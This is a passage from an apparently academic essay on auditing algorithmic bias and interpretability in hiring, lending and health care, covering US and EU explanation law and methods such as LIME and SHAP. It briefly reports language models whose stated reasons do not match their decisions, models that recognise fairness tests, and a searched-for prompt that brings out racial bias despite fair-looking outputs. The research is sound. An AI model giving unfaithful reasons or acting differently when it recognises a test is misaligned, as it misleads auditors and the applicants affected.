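Results like these depend on how the auditor asks the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Appearing first in a list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as, and possibly larger than, any they measured for race.

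When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model several identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the answer was usually that it was a test of fairness or bias. A good result on such an obvious test may be weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants, so they ran a disguised version with applications of varying quality. They found no racial gap there either, but they warn against treating the result as proof of fairness, because the study could have missed small effects.

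The researchers also caught an error in their own work. In one check, the Black and White names had appeared on different applications, which made it seem that changing the wording of the instructions reversed the gap between them. When the researchers compared names on comparable applications, the effect almost vanished.

Stating race outright may matter more than implying it through a name. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race directly in short mortgage applications. Three of the models showed racial gaps in interest rates at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points an earlier study found in human lending. The newer audits used different models as well as different prompts, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

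### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best test of the claim that audits never show why a model produces its outputs. It studies a commercial program used in American hospitals to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Hospitals and insurers were applying programs of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

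The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, and compared those with the same scores. At the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

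To estimate the effect on admissions, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input. Its fault lay in the label, the quantity it had learned to predict. The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people generally need more treatment, which raises their costs, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year.

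An audit that checked only how well the program predicted costs would not have found this bias. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients. The program was therefore biased about health even though it predicted cost accurately, and improving its cost predictions would have made it more certain to underestimate the needs of Black patients.

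Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only the label. They measured the share of Black patients in each model's highest-risk group.

| What the model learned to predict | Black patients in the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

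The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced this gap by 84%.

This is a counterexample to the claim that no audit can explain why a model produces its outputs, because the researchers explained the disparity without describing any calculation inside the program. Their explanation also meets Woodward's requirement, since it shows how the disparity would change if the label changed. A mechanist would still want to know the steps between a patient's records and the score, but finding and reducing the fault didn't require them.

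However, comparing groups was not enough to explain the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the program had learned to predict, had records of how ill the patients were, and could train new models. They acknowledge that outside researchers can document a disparity but will struggle to understand how and why it arises. Premise 2 therefore holds for an audit based on decisions alone, but not for one that also uses the training target and experiments with it.

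### Causes outside the model

Knowing what the program was trained to predict might have been more useful than complete access to its weights. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that an explanation confined to the model would probably have emphasised past costs without revealing that they reflected unequal access to care. They propose adding "socio-structural" explanations, which show how institutions, laws and customs contribute to a model's outputs.

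In an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to award only one A. Mary gets it, and someone explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. That can't be the whole explanation, since several students might have written one. Mary got the only A because hers was the best exam and because the teacher's rule allowed just one. A description of her exam, however detailed, would leave out the rule.

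In the hospital case, the equivalent of the teacher's rule is a health system in which Black patients receive less care for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons including poverty, transport, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices. Smart and Kasirzadeh conclude that anyone who wants to understand why the program discriminated has to know about this history as well as the label.

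The argument is persuasive about the disparity but less so as an account of the model, because unequal access to care does not explain how the program turns a particular patient's records into a score. "Why did this patient get this score?" is a question about the program's calculation, while "Why do Black patients get lower scores than equally sick White patients?" is also about the society that produced the data. A defender of the narrow view can accept everything Smart and Kasirzadeh say about the second question and still reserve the word "interpretation" for answers to the first.

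However, people usually commission a bias audit because they care about the disparity, which an account of the calculation may not explain. Even if the lender published every weight in Model 1, nobody could learn from them why so few members of group B live in the favoured postcodes.

### Is finding the cause the auditor's job?

Casper and colleagues made five objections to audits that rely on black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing companies, answered them one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

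| Objection from Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical records she can get, which show how real people fared |
| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately | True, but auditors decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass simple discrimination tests and still have biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a range of tests |
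| Methods for explaining a black box are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The results offer little help in fixing a fault | True, but an auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil concedes three of the five points but denies that they are faults. She also calls understanding an algorithm "a misleading and unattainable goal". So one of the firmest defenders of output audits agrees with the narrow view that they don't provide understanding. Unlike supporters of that view, she thinks an auditor doesn't need to understand the algorithm.

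Her reply about historical records is strong where a system has already judged many people, but records help least with unfamiliar cases. The lender's past decisions, for example, don't show how Model 1 would treat a new applicant with a good income and the wrong postcode. For changes of this kind, O'Neil proposes constant monitoring, which could catch the problem after it had harmed some people. Casper and colleagues also consider systems such as chatbots, whose users can type almost anything, so past use is a poorer guide.

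*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) offers evidence for the objection about biased reasoning. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names, a difference well within the range of chance. But its activations differed depending on the race the name suggested. When the researchers added a strongly magnified version of that difference to the activations for successful White applicants, almost all the approvals turned into refusals.

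O'Neil could reply that no applicant can alter a model's activations, but a related experiment is harder for her to dismiss. Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for instructions that would bring out the bias. One set never mentioned race but told Gemma to consider how far an applicant's name and region suggested "social credibility". With those instructions, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. An output audit using the same instructions would easily catch this, but the earlier result gave no sign of it, so passing an audit under one set of instructions doesn't rule out bias under another.

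Some recent evidence also supports O'Neil's distrust of explanations. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models assess 210 CVs for 14 jobs. The researchers found little or no bias associated with names, but the models' decisions often did not match the reasons the models gave, so an auditor is better off counting the decisions than trusting the reasons.

O'Neil's claim that auditors need only decide *whether* something is wrong is the most important of the replies, and the hardest to defend in full. In lending, a disparity may be acceptable if it comes from creditworthiness and discriminatory if it doesn't, so an auditor can't always tell whether it is wrong without knowing something about its cause. O'Neil's own example of people whom an algorithm treated badly is the Black patients in the hospital case. Knowing the label helped the researchers there with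 the repair, and it also let them rule out the defence that the program was unbiased because it predicted costs accurately.

Still, her division of labour fits the purpose of an audit, which is to detect harm and hold someone responsible for it. An audit doesn't have to explain a disparity if its findings can oblige someone else to do so. An outsider who finds a large disparity may be unable to explain it, but the company that built the system usually can. In US lending cases, according to Coots and colleagues, once a plaintiff shows that a particular policy produces a significant disparity, the lender has to justify the policy.

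A bias audit only works if people agree on what counts as harm. The AI Now Institute objects that companies sell audits although no clear standards exist, and that a company free to define the test may choose the harms that threaten it least. It also worries that audits distract from more basic questions, such as whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. O'Neil accepts that her methods have such limits. According to the institute, she has said she would never audit Facebook, because the harms are too widespread and varied for any simple template.

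## Does the law ask for a test of outcomes, an explanation, or both?

In lending and hiring, lawmakers and courts have decided much of what counts as harm. They usually treat testing for discrimination and explaining a decision as separate duties. A lender that treats all groups equally still breaks the law if it refuses someone without giving a reason, and explaining every refusal accurately doesn't rule out discrimination.

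### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, as when an employer rejects women for being women. Disparate impact means harming one group more than others through a practice that looks neutral but lacks a good enough justification, even if nobody intended the harm. An example is requiring office clerks to be six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men and has nothing to do with the job.

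To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff needs evidence about the reason for a decision, such as an email, a written policy, or a comparison of two applicants who differed only in race. Gao, Jiang and Yan made the same kind of comparison when they sent paired job applications to language models. In the lender's case, changing only an applicant's group would never alter either model's decision, so this test would find no disparate treatment. But if the lender chose Model 1 because postcodes would keep out group B, that would still be disparate treatment. The proof would probably be in the lender's correspondence, and no study of the model, from outside or inside, would uncover it.

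Disparate impact cases usually begin with statistics. In hiring, an impact ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. US agencies adopted this threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, in 1978. It is only a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap may count if the sample is large, and a ratio as low as the lender's 0.70 wouldn't decide a case on its own. The defendant can try to justify the practice. Even if the justification succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

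An output audit can provide the initial statistics but not the justification, which depends on the model the lender used. To find a less harmful alternative, engineers can train many versions of a model and look for one that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap. This combines model tweaking with output analysis, and it can succeed even if no one understands how the chosen version works.

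### The US retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The largest change so far for lenders is to the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in credit. For decades, that regulation included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule removing the test, effective July 21.

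When Coots and colleagues wrote in 2025, lenders had to justify significant disparities, but the federal credit regulation no longer requires this. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that before the change took effect, the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

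The CFPB argues that the credit act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit effects tests. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* quotes a former senior CFPB official who called the change "an open invitation" to banks and technology firms to discriminate by race. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, but the new rule governs lenders for now. The groups did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and the last written arguments are not due until January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

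Disparate impact claims can still be brought under other laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) noted in May that mortgage lenders still faced them under the Fair Housing Act, and that some state laws recognised them for other loans. Congress also wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Workers can still bring these claims themselves, even if federal agencies decline to.

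According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026), the rule shifts attention from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document their decisions. This mostly concerns what people do, so the shift is not mainly one from auditing towards interpretability. A complete account of Model 1's calculation would show that it relies on postcodes, but not why the lender wanted such a model.

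### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to making a bias audit a legal duty in itself. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Those who don't comply face civil penalties.

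Under the city's rules, the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the software gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.50 can publish that figure and keep using the software without breaching Local Law 144, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

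The auditor doesn't have to explain the ratios or examine how the software works. The nearest thing to an explanation is in the notice to candidates, which must name the job qualifications and characteristics that the software will assess. Candidates receive this before the assessment, so they can't learn from it why they failed. It is a very general explanation, of the kind that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi call *ex ante*.

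The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city especially struggled when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). If an employer publishes nothing, the city has no ratios to check, and rejected candidates may not know that software assessed them.

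These findings count against the law's design and enforcement more than against output audits as a method. But they weaken the case for O'Neil's division of labour, in which auditors detect a problem and someone else has to explain it, because Local Law 144 requires an audit without obliging anyone to explain or fix what the audit finds.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must give applicants they refuse the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Under the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, saying that an applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

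The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender who relied on the age of an applicant's car must list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

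Premise 1 also uses the words "how or why", but the regulation makes that explanation optional. A notice that satisfies the regulation might therefore not count as interpretation under the narrow view's definition. It would still contain information about the applicant's case that the lender's impact ratio lacks. Under Model 1, the notice would have to mention where the applicant lives, and under Model 2, it would mention income or length of employment.

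The commentary accepts more than one method of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor, such as income or job tenure, with the average among people who only just passed or with the average among all applicants.

| | Income | Job tenure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 34 | 12 | 46 |
| Average of those who just passed | 38 | 24 | 62 |
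| Average of all applicants | 44 | 18 | 62 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 4 points short on income and 12 short on tenure, so tenure is the main reason for her refusal. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on income and 6 short on tenure, so income is the main reason. Both answers are accurate, and they differ because the question "why was she refused?" doesn't specify which applicants to compare her with.

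Both methods suit a scoring system that awards separate points for each factor. Factors may interact in a neural network, in which case the lender needs another way to divide responsibility among them. The CFPB published two statements about this problem. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders using AI could not use reasons from a standard checklist if they did not fit the case. The bureau withdrew both statements on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty did not depend on the guidance. The 2026 rule also left the duty in place, since its changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes.

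### The European right to an explanation

When a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most such cases, they can also contest the decision, give their own point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns how much information is enough. A mobile phone company refused a contract to a woman the court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The agency told her little about the calculation except that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted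 the refusal.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

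The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let her contest the decision, so she has to be able to understand the explanation. The agency therefore can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. It also can't refuse on the ground that the process is too complicated to explain.

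This contradicts Wachter and colleagues, who denied in 2017 that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The reasoning resembles Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's account, in which a full list of weights may explain an output but people need something simpler that they can understand. The company would not satisfy the court by giving a customer only the list of steps that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require.

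The court also held that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Input perturbation produces this kind of information. If a lender had used Model 1 to refuse an applicant, it could tell her that the same application from another postcode would have succeeded, and that doubling her income would have made no difference. Anyone able to query the model could find this out without seeing its weights.

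The ruling is therefore good evidence that input perturbation can serve as an explanation in law, but the court said only that a national court *could* accept such information, not that it would always be enough. The explanation must also let the person understand which of her data the company used, and a single changed input might not do that. If Model 2 refused someone for low income, it would be true but nearly useless to tell her only that three more years in her job would not have helped. The explanation must also match the process that produced the decision, a requirement that a company could evade by manipulating the explanation.

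Companies can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against CK's. The EU Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. An outsider who can't see the model may therefore get help from an official who can.

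### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes both duties, in separate provisions. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used for employment and credit, must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct bias. Under Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, and the organisation must provide them. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision with a model's help.

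An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed part of the act in July 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the act applied from August 2, 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit, including the duties on bias, will not apply until December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, so on paper it already applies, but it is less clear whether anyone can use it yet. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of uses.

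The amendments also made bias audits easier. A new Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in any AI system. Previously the act allowed this only for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the wider permission creates no duty to look for bias. The permission is still a sharp contrast with the United States, where Coots and colleagues had to rely on guesses about borrowers' race.

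Opinions differ on how much Article 86 adds. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, suggests that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR has a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. After the ruling in CK's case, that doubt seems reasonable for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 may matter more when a loan officer makes the final decision.

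### What the lender would have to show

Suppose the lender operated in both the United States and the EU. Some of these rules would require different evidence or explanations for each of its two models, even though the models made identical decisions.

| Legal issue | Model 1 (postcode) | Model 2 (income and tenure) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, US | Changing only the applicant's group has no effect; the lender's motive may still matter | Same | In force |
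| Disparate impact, US | Ratio of 0.70; the lender defends the use of postcodes | Ratio of 0.70; the lender defends the use of income and tenure | Gone from the federal credit regulation; survives in housing law and some state laws |
| Notice of refusal, US | Place of residence | Income or length of employment | In force |
| GDPR explanation | How postcode was used, perhaps with the postcodes that would have succeeded | How income and tenure were used, perhaps with the amounts that would have succeeded | In force |
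| Article 86 explanation | The model's role and the main elements of the decision, including postcode | The model's role and the main elements, including income and tenure | Applies on paper; practical use uncertain before December 2027 |

The explanations the law requires would distinguish the two models, even though their approval rates can't. None of these explanations has to describe a mechanism in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and a tester who can change the inputs could find much of the required information.

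However, explanations are a poor substitute for an audit when the aim is to prove discrimination. The lender could send each of the 290 people it refused from group B a letter accurately explaining the refusal, and some might use it to correct a wrong address or an understated income. But none of them would learn from it that people in group A were 18 percentage points more likely to get a loan.

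## Does changing the inputs reveal what a model relies on?

Editing the postcode on an application can distinguish between the lender's two models, which its 1,000 past decisions could not do. Researchers have developed many methods from this idea, which differ mainly in how many inputs they change at once and how they summarise the results.

### Swapping one input

The simplest method is to change one input and keep the rest fixed, as Gao, Jiang and Yan did when they changed only the name on a job application. The tester can also use this method to find the source of the lender's approval gap. Suppose she gives a favoured postcode to 90 of the refused applicants in group B, so that 300 people in each group have one. Model 1 then approves all 90, which closes the gap of 18 percentage points, while Model 2 still refuses them all.

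However, a swap can test only the inputs a model receives. Neither model receives group membership, so the tester cannot swap it, even though Model 1 disadvantages group B through postcodes. She could swap postcodes instead, but only if she already suspected them. Hansen and Loftus (2023) warn in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* that methods of this kind can miss discrimination through such proxies.

### Shuffling and averaging

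Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one input. The tester shuffles that input at random among all the applicants, so that most people get someone else's postcode, and checks how much worse the predictions become. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, define the importance of an input as

average error after shuffling − average error before shuffling

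Suppose, as before, that 650 of the lender's 1,000 applicants would have repaid a loan. The lender refused 175 of those 650 and approved 35 people who would not have repaid, so 21% of its decisions were wrong. Under Model 1, shuffling the postcodes makes approval unrelated to repayment and raises the error rate to about 50%, so the importance of postcode is about 0.29. Under Model 2, the error rate stays at 21%, so the importance is zero.

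A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. To make one for income, the tester sets everyone's income to the same value, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The plot is flat for Model 1.

A flat plot doesn't prove that a model ignores an input, because averaging can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Hansen and Loftus simulated a job market in which the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. If two such effects were equally strong, a single plot for everyone would be flat, even though age mattered to every applicant. Separate plots for each gender would reveal the pattern, and so would an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws one line per person.

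The plots also depend on whose data the tester uses. In the simulation, 63% of one gender group applied for jobs but only 23% of the other, so a plot based on applicants describes a different population from one based on all job seekers. Hansen and Loftus doubt that any audit in a high-stakes dispute should rely on methods that treat the model as a black box. Their examples are good evidence that these plots can miss unfairness, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim that changing an input shows how the model responds to it. This is because most of the problems come from averaging the responses or from events before anyone used the model.

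### Fitting a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one decision at a time. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with some randomly chosen parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
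4. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for those closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the results, such as a weighted sum of a few parts.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, L measures how far g disagrees with f, π makes disagreements close to the original input count more, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

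Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The researchers then tried the model on websites about the same two subjects, where its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Judged by test accuracy alone, the first version looked better, but most people with no training in machine learning chose the second after seeing the explanations for both.

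The choice of parts limits what LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches won't reveal this rule, because the colour is in every patch. The weighted sum may also describe the model poorly if the model's behaviour changes sharply near the input, although the tester can measure how well the sum fits.

### Two sufficient reasons for one refusal

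Suppose the lender has a third model, which refuses anyone whose postcode or bank branch carries a warning flag. One applicant has both flags. If the tester clears only one of them, the model still refuses her because of the other. Someone who changed one input at a time would conclude that neither flag mattered, even though the two flags are the only reason she was refused. Ribeiro and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a one-at-a-time method on decision trees, where a single change often had no effect.

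*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which deals with the problem using Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change it makes.

Start with an applicant who has neither flag, whom the model would approve. If the postcode flag comes first, it turns the approval into a refusal and gets all the credit, while the branch flag then changes nothing and gets none. If the branch flag comes first, the credit goes the other way. Averaging the two orders gives each flag one half. The general formula for the credit of input i is

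φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of that set, and f is the model's output when it has only those inputs. Here M is 2, and writing 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval gives

φ(postcode) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

Lundberg and Lee consider methods that give each input a share and add the shares up. They show that only this method has all three of the following properties. The shares account for the model's whole output. An absent input gets no credit. An input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

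These properties make the division of credit fair, but they don't reveal the rule. A fourth model might refuse only applicants who have both flags. For such an applicant, the Shapley values are the same as under the third model.

| | Refuse if either flag is present | Refuse only if both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the postcode flag only | Still refused | Approved |
| Clear the branch flag only | Still refused | Approved |
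| Clear both flags | Approved | Approved |
| Shapley value of each flag | ½ | ½ |

The difference matters to the applicant, who needs to clear both flags under one rule but only one flag under the other. The tester can tell the rules apart by trying every combination of flags. This is easy with two flags, but twenty flags have more than a million combinations.

The values also depend on what the applicant is compared with. SHAP usually fills in missing inputs by averaging over other people's data instead of assuming the applicant has no flags. Suppose one in ten of the other applicants has each flag, and having one flag doesn't affect the chance of having the other. The third model would then refuse 19% of those applicants, leaving 0.81 to divide between the two flags, so each gets 0.405. Both answers are correct, just as the main reason for refusing credit could be income or job tenure,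 depending on which applicants the lender chose for comparison.

### Impossible people

Changing one input without changing the others can describe people who couldn't exist. Borgonovo and colleagues mention children who are retired, and people who graduated from high school before they were born. The training data contains no one like this, so the model has to extrapolate, and its predictions may be absurd. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had already made this criticism of permutation importance. The same criticism applies to partial dependence plots and to SHAP, which usually treats the inputs as independent.

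Borgonovo and colleagues give an example from 506 records of Boston house values, which average about 22.5. One house had a value of 8.8, and a regression model predicted 6.0. SHAP attributed a contribution of 448 to the local tax rate. The figure is so large because SHAP had run the model on combinations of inputs unlike those of any real house, and one of the resulting predictions was a house value of −1,000.

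One of several remedies they propose predicts each input from the others and shuffles only the part it can't predict, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the range of the data. In the same regression model, this reduced the permutation importance of a zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72. Extrapolation distorted the results much less for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) trained on the same data, so how serious the problem is depends on the model.

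But the remedy measures a different quantity, which is only the information that an input adds to what the others already provide. Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that gives equal weight to five inputs. When two inputs became strongly correlated, the correct importance of each fell from 0.167 to 0.033, although the formula had not changed.

The effect would be even greater for the lender. Among its 1,000 applicants, income and job tenure predict exactly who lives in a favoured postcode, so a tester who accepted only the combinations found in those records could never distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. The postcode swap can distinguish them because it creates applicants who aren't in the data. Someone with a good income and the wrong postcode is missing from these records but could easily apply, whereas a retired child could not exist. The tester has to decide which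 new combinations are possible, because the data alone can't determine that.

### Looking for spurious correlations

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow that it had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky.

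At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small, the students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and nearly half of them had suspected the snow or background before they saw an explanation.

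*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* examines cases where the investigator has no such suspicion. In one experiment, the researchers added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from the youngest age group, then trained models to estimate children's ages from the X-rays. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to images of older children and counted how often the prediction switched to the youngest group. They kept only models where this happened more than 85% of the time.

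They then tried three kinds of explanation: maps of the pixels that most affected the output, scores for the importance of human concepts, and lists of the most influential training images. They did not test LIME or SHAP. When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps and concept scores could reveal a visible signal such as the tag, but were unreliable for a blurred background. The maps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it. When the researchers looked only at ordinary images without the tag, none of the methods gave a clear sign that anything was wrong.

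An experiment with 200 people had similar results. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who weren't warned about spurious signals gave a flawed model a median rating of 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw none, so they had some doubts but did not reject it. Among those who were warned, only the group shown concept scores rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2.

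The researchers themselves used input perturbation to establish which models relied on the tag, and it worked because they knew about the tag, so these failures don't count against input perturbation as such. Two of the methods that failed, the pixel maps and the concept scores, use a model's gradients or activations, so access to the model's internals didn't make up for not knowing what to look for. More optimistically, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and concludes that some of them may detect unknown spurious correlations.

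### Automating the guesses

A computer might also help decide what to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest features that might affect a decision. They then generated two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. They gave both versions to the model under test and used McNemar's test to check whether one version succeeded more often. Because they were looking for unstated influences, they discarded any feature that the tested model regularly cited in its written reasoning.

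The researchers tested seven language models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The method found preferences related to gender and race that others had already found by hand, as well as some that nobody had listed. Three models had loan approval rates 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. One was more likely to select Spanish speakers for an interview, although the job didn't require Spanish.

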